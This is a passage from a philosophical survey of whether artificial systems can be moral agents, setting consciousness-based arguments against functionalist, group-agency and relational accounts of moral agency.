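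As Semler reports it, Raffaele Rodogno thinks that you can use the concept of wrongness correctly only if you understand when certain moral emotions are called for. He compares wrongness to the colour red. If a blind woman had a device that told her the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touched, she could work out most of what sighted people know about colours. But she couldn't grasp why some colours are calming, because that depends on how they look. Rodogno thinks that someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

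Duncan Purves and two colleagues base their argument about autonomous weapons on the idea of acting for reasons. Like McDowell, they doubt that any list of rules could capture morality, and suggest that moral judgment may need a felt quality. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier, whom most of us would be uneasy about sending to war even if he never shot the wrong person. But the sociopath is conscious and still has no tendency to treat other people's suffering as a reason, so the comparison doesn't show that only a conscious being could have that tendency. In a later paper that Semler cites, Purves and others do conclude that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious.

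*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives the most detailed argument for this view. Suppose you ask a zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain and so doesn't understand what it was doing to you.

Véliz also thinks that feelings move us to act. When we consider doing something, we imagine its effects on people in an "internal moral lab". We flinch at the thought of injuring someone because we remember what injuries feel like, and we look forward to making a friend happy partly because we know how pleasant happiness is. Following Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act morally without feelings like these. For a machine that feels nothing, values would just be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Véliz concludes that a being that can't feel can't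 value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

Some of Véliz's other examples are less relevant. A killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its actions, and a self-driving car can't decide to skip work and enjoy the countryside. But a lack of feeling doesn't seem to explain why these machines can't reconsider the purposes people built them for, since a zombie could at least behave as if it were reconsidering its own. Véliz also warns that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the people who design and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we hold responsible, but it isn't evidence about what moral agency requires.

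Steve Torrance describes a similar position, which he calls the Organic View. According to Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, the view holds that humanoid robots based on current computing technology couldn't be full moral agents, because they are unlikely to be sentient. Tollon (2020), in *The artificial view*, explains the argument. Imagine a robot that can tell which creatures have feelings and can work out how its actions would affect them, but can't feel any concern for them. It might seem fair to judge its actions morally, since it could use this knowledge to guide them. Torrance answers that moral decisions take "empathic rationality", in which you identify with what other people are experiencing and this helps you decide what to do. Only a sentient being could do that, so only a sentient being could have genuine moral concern. (Tollon notes that Torrance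 never explicitly endorses the Organic View, though he seems to favour it.)

Another assumption of the Organic View is that only moral patients can be moral agents. This gives a separate reason to think that moral agents must be conscious, because many people think that only a being with feelings can be a moral patient. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) ties moral status closely to the ability to experience satisfaction or suffering, especially for moral patients.

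### Acting without feeling

Semler answers these arguments by imagining that computer scientists ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The robot can have any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. Semler argues that it could have all four capacities that moral agents need: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

Semler holds that intentional action comes from beliefs, desires and intentions, and argues that none of these states has to feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, which leads her to pack her passport for a trip to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but she may feel no longing for it. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but her intention to raise it doesn't feel like anything.

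Desire is the hardest of the three, because wanting something often involves a feeling. Some theories define desires in terms of pleasure. Semler objects that if getting what you want *causes* pleasure, the pleasure can't be the same thing as the desire. The more popular theories define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action.

However, Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious and could bring these states to mind. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes the phenomenal intentionality hypothesis, which holds that thoughts are about things only because of their connection with conscious experience. If this is right, Kaitlyn's belief is about Switzerland partly because she could become conscious of that belief, and a robot without experiences would have no beliefs at all. Semler's examples don't refute this hypothesis. But as Mogensen points out,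 it is hard to reconcile with cognitive science, which often explains people's behavior by mental representations that have no link to consciousness.

### Concepts of pain and wrong

Semler thinks that moral agents need concepts like *wrong* and *pain*, and that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. To be a moral agent, a robot should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Semler argues that none of this requires experience. You can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, as long as you know that it is rough.

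Pain is a harder case, because how it feels seems to be the most important thing about it. Semler replies that we have one concept for our own pain and another for other people's, and that the second doesn't involve feeling the pain. A robot with only the second concept would still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

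Semler makes three replies to Rodogno. First, it is too strict to say that the blind woman lacks the concept of red just because she can't make a few inferences about it. Second, she can learn many such inferences from other people, for example that blue makes them feel calm. Third, nobody has shown that a being without moral emotions would misuse the word "wrong", and a zombie would use it exactly as we do.

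Rodogno could answer that the zombie only says the right words. But the zombie never makes a mistake we could point to, so Rodogno couldn't argue that moral emotions are necessary for using the concept correctly. He would have to argue instead that the zombie doesn't understand the concept. Rodogno also thinks that people need emotions to learn what wrongness is. This may be true of human children, but Semler thinks that another kind of being could learn it from examples or definitions.

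### Being moved by reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower one, on which nobody would get hurt. To be responsive to moral reasons, he must notice that the possible injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his plans because of it.

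A robot could do all three without feeling anything. It could learn that someone is in pain from what a third person says, or by recognising the effects of pain on the nervous system. Semler thinks it matters whether an agent gets this information, not how.

Véliz objects that an agent must feel the pull of a reason before that reason can change what the agent does. Semler replies that people often make moral decisions without feeling such a pull, or when they feel equally strong pulls in different directions. If we discovered that a woman had made a long series of thoughtful moral decisions and that feelings had influenced none of them, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring moral reasons.

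Semler accepts that consciousness is one of the main ways humans gain moral information and understanding, and that it makes our decisions quicker and more accurate. Someone who sees a friend wince knows at once that something is wrong. Empathy helps us consider other people, and a guilty conscience can stop us from doing something we would regret. A robot without these feelings would need substitutes, such as careful reasoning or rules of thumb based on past experience. But feelings also lead people to make mistakes, as when a frightened soldier shoots too soon, so they aren't an ideal that every other agent must match.

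Véliz's appeal to Hume also raises the question of why a robot would act on the reasons it recognised. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people help others just because it is right, then moral motivation doesn't have to aim at pleasure.

That is true, but it doesn't answer Véliz, because a feeling can move you without being your goal. Juliet wanted the punching to stop for Benvolio's sake, but her distress still moved her. Semler's better reply is that the robot could *desire* that other people be well off. If desires are just states that combine with beliefs to produce action, the robot can have everything it needs to be motivated, even if Hume is right that beliefs never motivate us by themselves. Mogensen notes that several of the best-known modern followers of Hume don't mention feelings when they define desire.

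Defining desires by what they do creates a different problem, which Mogensen illustrates with an example from Warren Quinn. A man turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. In a sense he desires that radios be on, which explains his behaviour but doesn't make it sensible. A robot that helped people only in the way this man turns on radios wouldn't be acting for moral reasons.

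Declan Smithies thinks that the man lacks a disposition to *feel* a desire to turn on radios, while Quinn thinks he lacks the belief that there is something good about it. Mogensen argues that either one would make sense of his behaviour. This seems right, and it fits Marcia on the day she feels nothing but drives to the airport anyway. Semler's robot believes that helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right, so its behaviour makes more sense than the man's, provided a being without feelings can have beliefs about what is good.

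### Governing yourself without feeling

Mogensen defends a related claim with an imaginary person called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. Artemis reflects on what to do, makes generally accurate judgments about what is worthwhile, knows enough about the world to act on them, and didn't get her values through manipulation. Mogensen argues that this is enough to make her autonomous, in the sense that she governs her own life. His description of Artemis doesn't include emotions, moods or feelings of pain.

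Mogensen thinks that things can go well or badly *for* someone only if they can have such feelings, because what is good for you can't leave you unmoved. So Artemis could be autonomous without having any welfare. He argues that we could still wrong her, since we already think that respecting people involves more than promoting their welfare. For example, it would be wrong to slip meat into your vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she never noticed and the protein did her good. Similarly, it would be wrong to kill Artemis to give a hamster a juicy berry.

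If this is right, it undermines one route to the consciousness requirement. Even if every moral agent must be a moral patient, it doesn't follow that every moral agent must be able to suffer. But Mogensen is asking whether others can wrong Artemis, not whether she can do wrong. He also stipulates that her judgments about value are accurate, so her case can't show that someone without feelings could make such judgments. (Véliz would say that this is exactly what Artemis couldn't do.)

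Artemis might also be conscious, even though nothing feels good or bad to her. Mogensen gives two main reasons why autonomy might require consciousness.

One argument comes from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialised systems at once. An agent that couldn't share information in this way might be unable to coordinate its actions in light of all its reasons. If so, any autonomous being would be conscious. But consciousness wouldn't then be an extra test for moral agents, because a robot with all of Semler's capacities would also be conscious, whether or not its designers intended it.

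The other reason is about knowledge. People with blindsight have no visual experience of objects in part of their visual field, but can reliably guess whether something is there. Mogensen thinks they aren't justified in *believing* that an object is there, because they have no visual experience of it. If perception justifies beliefs only through experience, a zombie has no justified beliefs about what it sees, and so isn't rational enough to be autonomous.

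This argument challenges Semler, whose robot must find out who is hurt before it can help them. But a patient who learned that their guesses were nearly always correct could start to rely on them, and the robot could likewise have good evidence that its sensors are accurate. Defenders of the argument can reply that the patient needs conscious experience to check the guesses, and that a zombie can check its sensors only against other sensors. Whether that kind of checking is enough depends on a larger dispute about what justifies beliefs, which Mogensen doesn't claim to settle.

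*Artificial Persons* argues that a being without any experiences could in principle have the two *moral powers* that, in Rawls's political philosophy, make people free and equal citizens. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is roughly a view of what would make one's own life worthwhile. The paper doesn't claim that any existing AI system has both powers.

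The hardest claim to defend here is that such a being could act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them. Rawls drew this distinction to exclude citizens who follow the rules only while it suits them. *Artificial Persons* concludes that the distinction depends on how robust their commitment is. Citizens who act from justice would keep to it even if they could gain by abandoning it, and a being without feelings could be just as reliable.

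Reliability in changing political circumstances isn't quite enough to show that someone acts from justice. A man who obeys just laws because he is terrified of hell will go on obeying them when he could profit by cheating, but he isn't acting from justice. To tell him apart from a just citizen, we would have to ask what he would do if he stopped believing in hell. The account can handle this case if it also includes changes like this one, and it still wouldn't need to mention feelings.

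For the second power, *Artificial Persons* gives the example of an artist devoted to her work who doesn't care whether it makes her happy. She clearly has a conception of the good, and Rawls wouldn't tell her to choose a different one. Someone might object that nothing could be good for a being that has no feelings about anything. *Artificial Persons* replies that this objection misuses an idea that ought to protect people from being told what is good for them. If a being has worked out what it values, we would be overbearing to tell it that none of this counts.

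Mogensen uses the same idea about being left cold to argue that Artemis has no welfare, so the two defences of agents without feelings differ on whether anything can be good for such agents. In both, an agent can direct its own life without feelings. The argument about Rawls is weaker as an argument about moral agency, because Rawls wanted a conception of citizens that people with very different theories of the mind could all accept. Véliz could agree that a zombie meets this political standard and still deny that it understands what it does to people.

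### Knowing that pain is bad

Understanding is the last of Semler's four capacities, and it takes more than responding to reasons. A person might follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why its rules make sense. Semler borrows Alison Hills's account, on which you understand why something is wrong if you can follow and give explanations of why it is wrong, work out from the reasons that it is wrong, and do the same in similar cases. For example, someone who understands why it is wrong to read a friend's diary should be able to see what is wrong with reading her messages. A robot could have these reasoning abilities.

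One objection is that moral understanding also requires feeling. Semler discusses Paulina Sliwa's view that emotions can give us a fuller grasp of what makes an action wrong. But Sliwa also thinks there are several ways to gain moral understanding, and Semler concludes that a robot could use the ones that don't involve emotion. The robot could work out what people are feeling without sharing their feelings. Its understanding might be less rich than ours, though human moral understanding is often incomplete too.

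Véliz and Semler agree that you needn't have had a particular experience to understand why it matters. Véliz says someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, and Semler says people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone else is a refugee. But Véliz thinks you need some experience of pleasure and pain to make sense of everyone else's, while Semler thinks you could know that pain is bad, and why, without ever having felt anything.

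Semler argues that moral understanding depends less on our own experience than it seems to. Someone with depression could fairly criticise a person who thinks that having been sad tells them what depression is like. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

Neither example is very convincing. Mel's sadness isn't enough for her to understand depression, but she might understand it even less if she had never been sad. And although we can't imagine being an octopus, we worry about its suffering because we think of it as something like ours. Semler admits that all these people are conscious and that the argument is partly speculative, because we know of no being that has moral understanding without consciousness. So Semler asks defenders of the requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having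 felt some pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

Véliz could answer that pain is bad because of how it feels. Someone who has never felt anything might know that pain is bad only as you can know from reviews that a film is funny. You could recommend the film and predict when people will laugh without knowing what was funny about it. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red. Semler uses Mary to show that someone can have the concept of red without having seen it, but the example also suggests that Mary was missing something, and a zombie would be missing the same sort of thing about pain.

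It is less clear that the zombie needs this missing knowledge to act for a moral reason. Besides knowing that pain is bad, it knows that people in severe pain can't sleep or think about anything else, and that they will give up almost anything to make it stop. These are good reasons not to hurt someone, and you don't need to have been in pain to see that. If the zombie steps off your foot because of facts like these, and would do so even if it had to give something up, it seems to be responding to much of what makes hurting you wrong. Véliz can correctly reply that it still doesn't know how the pain would have felt to you, but people who have never given birth also lack some of this knowledge when they help a woman in labour.

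Semler's other question is harder for Véliz to answer, because many wrongs have little to do with pain. The vegan housemate never finds out about the meat, and it does her no harm. To see why it is wrong to trick her, you have to understand that she has decided how to live and that you have no right to overrule her decision. It isn't obvious how having felt pain would help you understand that. Véliz could reply that nobody without feelings could care about the housemate's decision, but this repeats the earlier claim about motivation, which fails if a desire doesn't have to be felt. So even if Véliz is right about pain, a zombie might still be able to act for some moral reasons. An agent that understood why it is wrong to deceive people, but not fully why it is wrong to burn them, might still be a moral agent, though a strange and perhaps dangerous one.

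## The views that look to observable functions or to social practice

A zombie would behave exactly as we do, so anyone who thinks it could be a moral agent may wonder whether behaviour is all that matters. Some philosophers define moral agency by a being's observable behaviour, without reference to its mind. Others define it by how people treat the being, or ought to treat it.

### A machine made of matchboxes

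Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the best-known account of moral agency that leaves out the mind in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They defend a "mind-less morality", on which a moral agent needn't have free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi (2013) sets out the argument at greater length in *The Ethics of Information*.

It starts from the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features we are considering. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a *level of abstraction*. The fewer details a level includes, the more abstract it is. If we record only whether a thing has effects on its surroundings, then a woman called Alice is an agent, but so is an earthquake. This level is too abstract to be useful, so they add three conditions:

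- *Interactivity*: the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without anything outside prompting the change.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Suppose we watch several things through a video camera for thirty seconds. A rock meets none of these three conditions, and Alice meets all of them. A pendulum changes by itself but doesn't respond to anything, and a postbox takes in letters but does nothing by itself.

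Floridi uses Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961, to show how much the level of abstraction matters. Menace consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. The beads in each box stand for the moves it can make there, and an operator picks a bead at random to decide its move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during the game, which makes those moves less likely next time. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. After enough games, Menace never loses.

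We can describe Menace at two levels. At the first, we watch a long series of games but can't see inside the boxes. Menace responds to its opponent, and the position on the board doesn't determine its moves. The way it chooses also seems to change, since it stops making moves that lost earlier games. At this level it meets all three conditions, so it is an agent. At the second level, we can also see the beads and read the operator's instructions. The instructions are always to draw a bead at random and update the boxes after the game, and only the number of beads changes. Menace isn't adaptable at this level, so it isn't an agent.

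The same is true of a spam filter that learns which emails you want. It is an agent at the level of a user who sees only which messages get through, but not at the level of an engineer who reads its code. One might object that looking inside a machine can't stop it from being an agent. Floridi replies that neuroscience might one day let us describe people in the same way, and we wouldn't want to conclude that there had never been any moral agents. He says we always choose a level for some purpose, and we have to justify that purpose.

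### Good and evil within a tolerance

Floridi's only further condition for an agent to be a *moral* agent is that its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines watching two agents, H and W, at work in a hospital. Both respond to changes in a patient's condition, make decisions without waiting for a prompt, and revise their procedures based on past successes and failures. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. One is a human and the other a computer program. If you can't tell which is which from what you observed, Floridi thinks you should accept that both are moral agents.

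Whether an agent is good or evil depends on a threshold. To set one, we follow three steps:

1. Choose the observable features that matter. For a device that controls the temperature of a ward, these might include measurements of how well the patients are.
2. Define a function that turns those features into a single value, such as the distance between how well the patients are and how well we want them to be.
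3. Decide how large that value may get. This limit is the *tolerance*. The device is morally good as long as the value stays within it.

For the spam filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. People have to choose the tolerance using their ethical judgement. Floridi doubts that anybody could define such a function for human beings, because we probably can't express everything relevant about them in numbers.

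Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame a spam filter. But he distinguishes being *responsible* for something, which requires the right intentional states, from being *accountable* for it, which for him means only being the source of something good or evil. Parents judge what small children do before the children are old enough to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, even though the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus killed his father despite trying hard not to, so Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility".

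Floridi also has a practical reason for calling software accountable. Large teams write it, often using outside components whose origins nobody has checked, and it may keep changing after its release. When it does harm, there may be no individual who is clearly accountable. He suggests dealing with the program directly by modifying, isolating or deleting it, as antivirus software does with infected files. Its designers would still be responsible for what they build.

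### Whether this is still about moral agency

An obvious objection is that Floridi and Sanders are describing something other than moral agency. Semler says their account revises the concept, and that anyone who revises it must explain why it needs revising.

A population of drug-resistant bacteria in Floridi's hospital responds to antibiotics, mutates without being prompted, and changes its responses as resistance spreads. It also kills patients. It seems to meet every condition for being a moral agent, but nobody would wonder whether it had acted for a moral reason. The hospital would isolate and destroy it, as Floridi recommends for harmful software, and could do so without thinking of bacteria as moral agents.

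Floridi could accept that bacteria count as moral agents and reply that his critics wrongly reduce all moral evaluation to questions of responsibility. He is right that moral evaluation involves more than responsibility. Semler also thinks that beings like Lennie can do wrong without being responsible for it, but he requires them to have moral concepts. Floridi's examples don't show that this requirement is unnecessary. Oedipus had moral concepts but didn't know who his parents were. The dog has no moral concepts, but we would naturally say it was good that the dog found the missing person, not that the dog did its duty.

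He also argues that intentional states are unnecessary because we can't observe them directly. Behdadi and Munthe point out that recognising moral agents by their behaviour doesn't force us to redefine moral agency as that behaviour. We could keep the ordinary concept and treat whatever behaves like a moral agent as if it were one.

The method of levels doesn't favour Floridi's conditions either, because a definition can depend on a level and still be much more demanding than his. If we want to trace the source of some harm, his level may be a good choice. But if we want to know whether something can act for moral reasons, we should choose a level at which we can observe how it behaves when the reasons change. For example, we might check whether the hospital program would still give a drug after learning that the patient had refused it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses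 the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

### Companies and computers

Christian List and Philip Pettit have a more demanding account, which they developed for organisations. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, explains that an agent in their sense represents how things are, has some aim for how things should be, and acts to close the gap. Its actions must also make sense given what it represents and aims for. If a thermostat registers 15°C, aims for 25°C and responds by cooling the room to 10°C, we can't interpret it as an agent unless we assume it is malfunctioning.

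An agent must meet three further conditions to be fit to be held responsible. Suppose a drug company learns that one of its medicines may damage the heart.

1. The company faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad. It can withdraw the medicine or go on selling it.
2. It can make moral judgements about its options. Its safety board can collect evidence of the harm and consider whether the benefits justify it.
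3. It controls which option it takes. If the board votes to withdraw the medicine, sales stop.

List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organisation like this can bear responsibility beyond that of its members. One reason is that its judgements can differ from those of most of its members, as List and Pettit have shown with voting examples. Suppose the board's three members vote separately on whether the medicine damages hearts and on whether such damage would justify withdrawing it. Ana says yes to both, Ben only to the first, and Carla only to the second. Both proposals pass by two votes to one, so the board withdraws the medicine, although Ben and Carla each think it should stay on sale.

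*Group agency and artificial intelligence* (List, 2021) tentatively extends this view to machines. Organisations and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. List thinks that if a suitably organised company can meet the conditions for responsibility, an AI system might be able to meet them too. He treats consciousness as a separate matter, but says it might justify giving such systems a stronger moral status if they ever had it.

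List's account is still about moral agency, unlike Floridi's, because its conditions exclude bacteria, which can't make moral judgements. But the comparison between companies and computers is incomplete, because companies are made of people. Two of the board's three members disagree with its decision, but everyone who voted understood what heart damage is. The example therefore shows that a responsible agent needn't have a single mind of its own, but not that there could be one with no minds in it at all.

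List could answer that it matters whether the system can make the judgements, not how it makes them. Laukyte describes an artificial agent that must divide scarce resources between people. If it recognises that refusing someone may harm them, takes account of who needs the resources most, and divides them accordingly, we can treat it as understanding that the choice is a moral one. Laukyte means only that its behaviour would be consistent with such understanding. That is enough for someone who, like Semler, thinks moral understanding is a set of abilities, provided the abilities are rich enough. It won't satisfy Véliz, who would say that the system doesn't know what harm is.

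List also worries about cases in which an AI system causes harm and nobody is responsible. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral agency or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, since there are other ways to check the quality of a system. The objection seems right for regulation, because we can make a machine such as a lift safe enough to use without making it a moral agent.

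### How a being appears to us

Mark Coeckelbergh thinks the search for the right capacities is a mistake. When you thank a colleague or get angry with a neighbour, you respond to how they look, talk and act, without first checking whether they have mental states. He proposes that we approach robots in the same way and ask whether they appear to us as morally responsible agents. He calls moral agency based on appearance "virtual" moral agency.

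Semler points out that this proposal can be read in two ways. Coeckelbergh may be replacing the usual capacities with others, so that moral agency itself depends on how a being appears, and a robot would need a convincing appearance of remorse instead of remorse itself. Or he may still require the usual capacities and treat a convincing appearance as good evidence of them, which would bring him close to ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is enough to justify ascribing moral status.

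David Gunkel goes further and questions the common assumption that we should find out what something is before deciding how to treat it. Drawing on a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Gunkel considers the possibility that ethics comes first. On this view, another being confronts us and we respond to it as someone who matters. We credit it only afterwards with the properties that are supposed to justify our response.

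Gunkel and other relationists mostly write about which beings we can wrong, not which beings can do wrong. Philosophers have also made practice-based arguments about the moral agency of animals. Semler thinks the relationist approach is worth testing on moral agency too, but raises three problems for it.

The first problem is that this view helps us little with strangers. Nobody has a history with TJ, the extraterrestrial, so we would have to rely on first impressions. Those depend on things like whether TJ is cute, and companies have a financial incentive to build AI that makes a good impression.

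The second is that relationships seem to depend on capacities. More people now keep pigs as pets and have come to think that pigs matter more than they had thought. The relationships helped them see this, but people can form such relationships with pigs only because pigs are intelligent and can learn. Similarly, someone who has grown fond of a voice on the telephone will probably reconsider after learning that it is a recording.

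The third problem is bias. People form relationships more easily with dogs than with shrimp, whether or not shrimp can suffer. People have also excluded members of oppressed groups from the moral community because they couldn't imagine having the right sort of relationship with them.

Relationists have a good reply to the last point. People who wanted to exclude women or slaves often appealed to capacities too, claiming that they were less rational. A list of criteria can't stop people who are determined to misapply it, and living and working with someone can do more to correct a prejudice than any list. Still, the problem with the claim that women were less rational is that it was false, and we can say so only if there are facts about people's capacities that don't depend on the relationships they have been allowed to form.

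A relationist can also point out that relationships sometimes create capacities. Parents ask a two-year-old to say sorry long before she understands what an apology is, and this is partly how she comes to understand it. If McGeer and Pettit are right, blame does something similar for adults. This is a weakness in the idea that we should always examine a being before deciding how to treat it, because a child who had to pass the examination first might never learn enough to pass it. But treating the pig as accountable wouldn't create such capacities in it, however patient its owner was. The relationship helps the child become a moral agent because she can already learn from it. Torrance makes the related point that the physical world and the biology of society's members both support social life and limit what it can be.

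### How far to include a machine

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about moral agency in machines has been confused and of little practical use. They want us to ask how far to include a machine in the practices in which we hold one another responsible, instead of asking what the conditions for moral agency are. They add that we could discuss this without using the term "moral agent".

Suppose a program that helps prioritise patients in an emergency department makes a serious mistake. When a nurse makes such a mistake, colleagues ask her to explain it, expect her to regret it, help her improve and perhaps discipline her. The hospital could include the program in some of these practices, for example by requiring it to give its reasons and accept corrections, without anyone expecting an apology. Behdadi and Munthe mention Sven Nyholm's suggestion that people and machines working together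 could share agency and responsibility. They also compare very advanced machines to children, whom we hold responsible for more as they grow up.

This is a sensible way to run a hospital, but it is less clear that it replaces the old question. To decide whether to ask the program for its reasons, we need to know whether it can report them accurately, and there is no point in disciplining it unless discipline affects what it does. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this by saying that all the features from the old debate can still count as considerations in the new one. They would presumably reply that we only need to examine the features that bear on a particular practice, and don't have to agree on which of them add up to moral agency. That is true, and it may be enough for a hospital.

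But a practice can be useful even when the judgements it expresses are false. Behdadi and Munthe themselves ask whether we should hold infants responsible if doing so had social benefits. Most people would say this would be unfair, because infants can't yet understand what they did. If that is the reason, capacities limit which practices are justified, and aren't just one consideration among others.

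They also suggest that, when in doubt, we should count machines as moral agents, since it would be worse to exclude a moral agent than to include something that isn't one. But if the hospital blames the program, it may be slower to blame the company that sold it, as Véliz warned.

Behdadi and Munthe also acknowledge that their approach may not yield a test that includes all the people who belong in our practices while keeping out machines that don't. They don't know how serious this problem is, but the old debate had it too.

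### Why a list of facts might never be enough

Daniel Dennett's 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood" gives a reason to think that no list of facts could settle who is a moral agent. Dennett is discussing persons, but one of the things he means by a person is a being that is morally accountable, and he suggests six necessary conditions for being one:

- It is rational.
- We can attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
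- Others take a certain attitude towards it, and treat it as a person.
- It can treat others the same way in return.
- It can communicate in language.
- It is self-conscious in a special way, which lets it reflect on its own desires and try to change them.

The list combines things a being can do with something that other people do, namely treating it as a person. Even so, Dennett doesn't think that meeting all six conditions would be enough. His argument goes roughly like this:

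1. Conditions like rationality are ideals. Nobody is perfectly rational, so if we applied them strictly, there would be no persons.
2. We therefore have to ask whether someone comes *close enough* to the ideal.
3. The facts about a being don't tell us how close is close enough, and any pass mark we set would be arbitrary.
4. So the facts can't by themselves guarantee that someone is a person. In calling him one, we are also judging him against a norm.

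Dennett thinks this matters most when something has gone badly wrong. If a man has killed his family for reasons that make no sense to anyone, we may doubt that he was rational enough to be accountable. More facts about him will help, but we could know all of them and still disagree about whether to hold him responsible.

The third step doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. No fact about hair determines how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but baldness isn't a normative concept. Dennett's better point is that rationality is a standard for how people *ought* to think, so we are evaluating someone when we call him rational. But even when a concept includes a standard, facts can settle whether many people meet it. A surgeon who operates on the wrong patient because she was drunk is clearly accountable, and a patient with advanced dementia who hits the surgeon clearly isn't. Wilson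 (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, describes Dennett's conditions as necessary and "almost sufficient", which seems about right. They leave us with a decision to make only in borderline cases.

### Deciding who belongs

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that the place of AI in our moral system is a question about what we should do. In her view, we can't discover whether AI systems are moral agents or patients, because societies are constantly remaking both their machines and their ethics. She thinks we could build machines that are moral agents or patients, but shouldn't.

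Semler thinks this view is deeply problematic, though tempting for technology because we make it. It would let existing members of the moral community keep others out merely because those others were unwanted. A defender could say that the decision mustn't be arbitrary. Semler replies that it would then need a consistent basis, and we already have criteria for counting human beings as moral agents, so excluding a machine that met the same criteria would be arbitrary.

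One objection is that machines differ from humans because people design them for their own purposes. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argue that computer systems are never fully independent of their designers, so what these systems can do doesn't force any conclusion about their moral status. Semler points out that human beings aren't fully independent either, since genes, evolution and parents shape them. Anyone who thinks a designer's intentions rule out moral agency would need a further argument to explain why a strict upbringing doesn't.

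Bryson's argument is stronger when it concerns what we should build. Semler agrees that people can choose whether to make machines with certain characteristics, and treats whether they should as a separate question. Bryson may well be right that we shouldn't make artificial moral agents. But if a company made one anyway, refusing to hold it responsible wouldn't take away its ability to act for moral reasons.

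## Does a criterion say what moral agency is, or only give evidence of it?

Floridi holds that behaving in certain ways is all there is to being a moral agent, while Semler treats behaviour as evidence of the capacities a moral agent needs. They could therefore agree about everything a robot does and still disagree about what its behaviour shows. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew the relevant distinction between kinds of criterion in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934.

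Wittgenstein's example is angina, which in his day could mean a severe throat infection. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says "I found the bacillus in his blood" has then given what Wittgenstein calls a *criterion*, because "angina" means having that infection. A doctor who says "His throat is inflamed" has given only a *symptom*, which doctors have learned from experience goes along with the disease. Wittgenstein's criteria are constitutive criteria, and his symptoms are evidential ones.

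He added that people often can't say which signs define a thing and which merely accompany it. He thought that doctors asked this about a disease would mostly have to decide on the spot. The same is true of moral agency. People can list things that moral agents typically do, such as apologising and keeping inconvenient promises, but nobody has found a defining feature that all sides accept.

Wittgenstein later wrote that an inner process needs outward criteria. Many readers take him to mean that groaning is evidence of pain because of what the word "pain" means, not because someone found that the two go together. Apologising may be related to moral agency in the same way, since it is hard to see how a child could learn what a moral agent is without learning to recognise apologies and similar behaviour. But an actor can groan without being in pain, and TJ could apologise without being a moral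 agent, so such behaviour is still evidence, even if it is more than a symptom.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely enabling

Whether a criterion is constitutive or evidential is a separate question from whether it is necessary or sufficient. Criteria for being a grandmother can illustrate each combination.

| | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | She has had a child | She has a daughter who has a son |
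| Evidential | She is over twelve | A DNA test matches her to a grandchild |

No one under twelve has lived long enough to become a grandmother, so a birth certificate can rule a girl out, even though being over twelve is not part of what it is to be a grandmother. Having a daughter who has a son is part of what makes some women grandmothers, but other women are grandmothers because they have a son who has a daughter.

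Semler thinks that responsiveness to moral reasons is both necessary for being a responsible moral agent and constitutive, meaning that it is part of what makes something such an agent. Someone who believes in several kinds of moral agency could say that the ability to act from duty, which Kant's grieving man has, is constitutive and sufficient but not necessary, because affectionate people can be moral agents in another way. Among humans, being more than a few months old is necessary but only evidential. Being a typical adult human is sufficient but also evidential, since most philosophers don't think that being human is itself what makes someone a moral agent.

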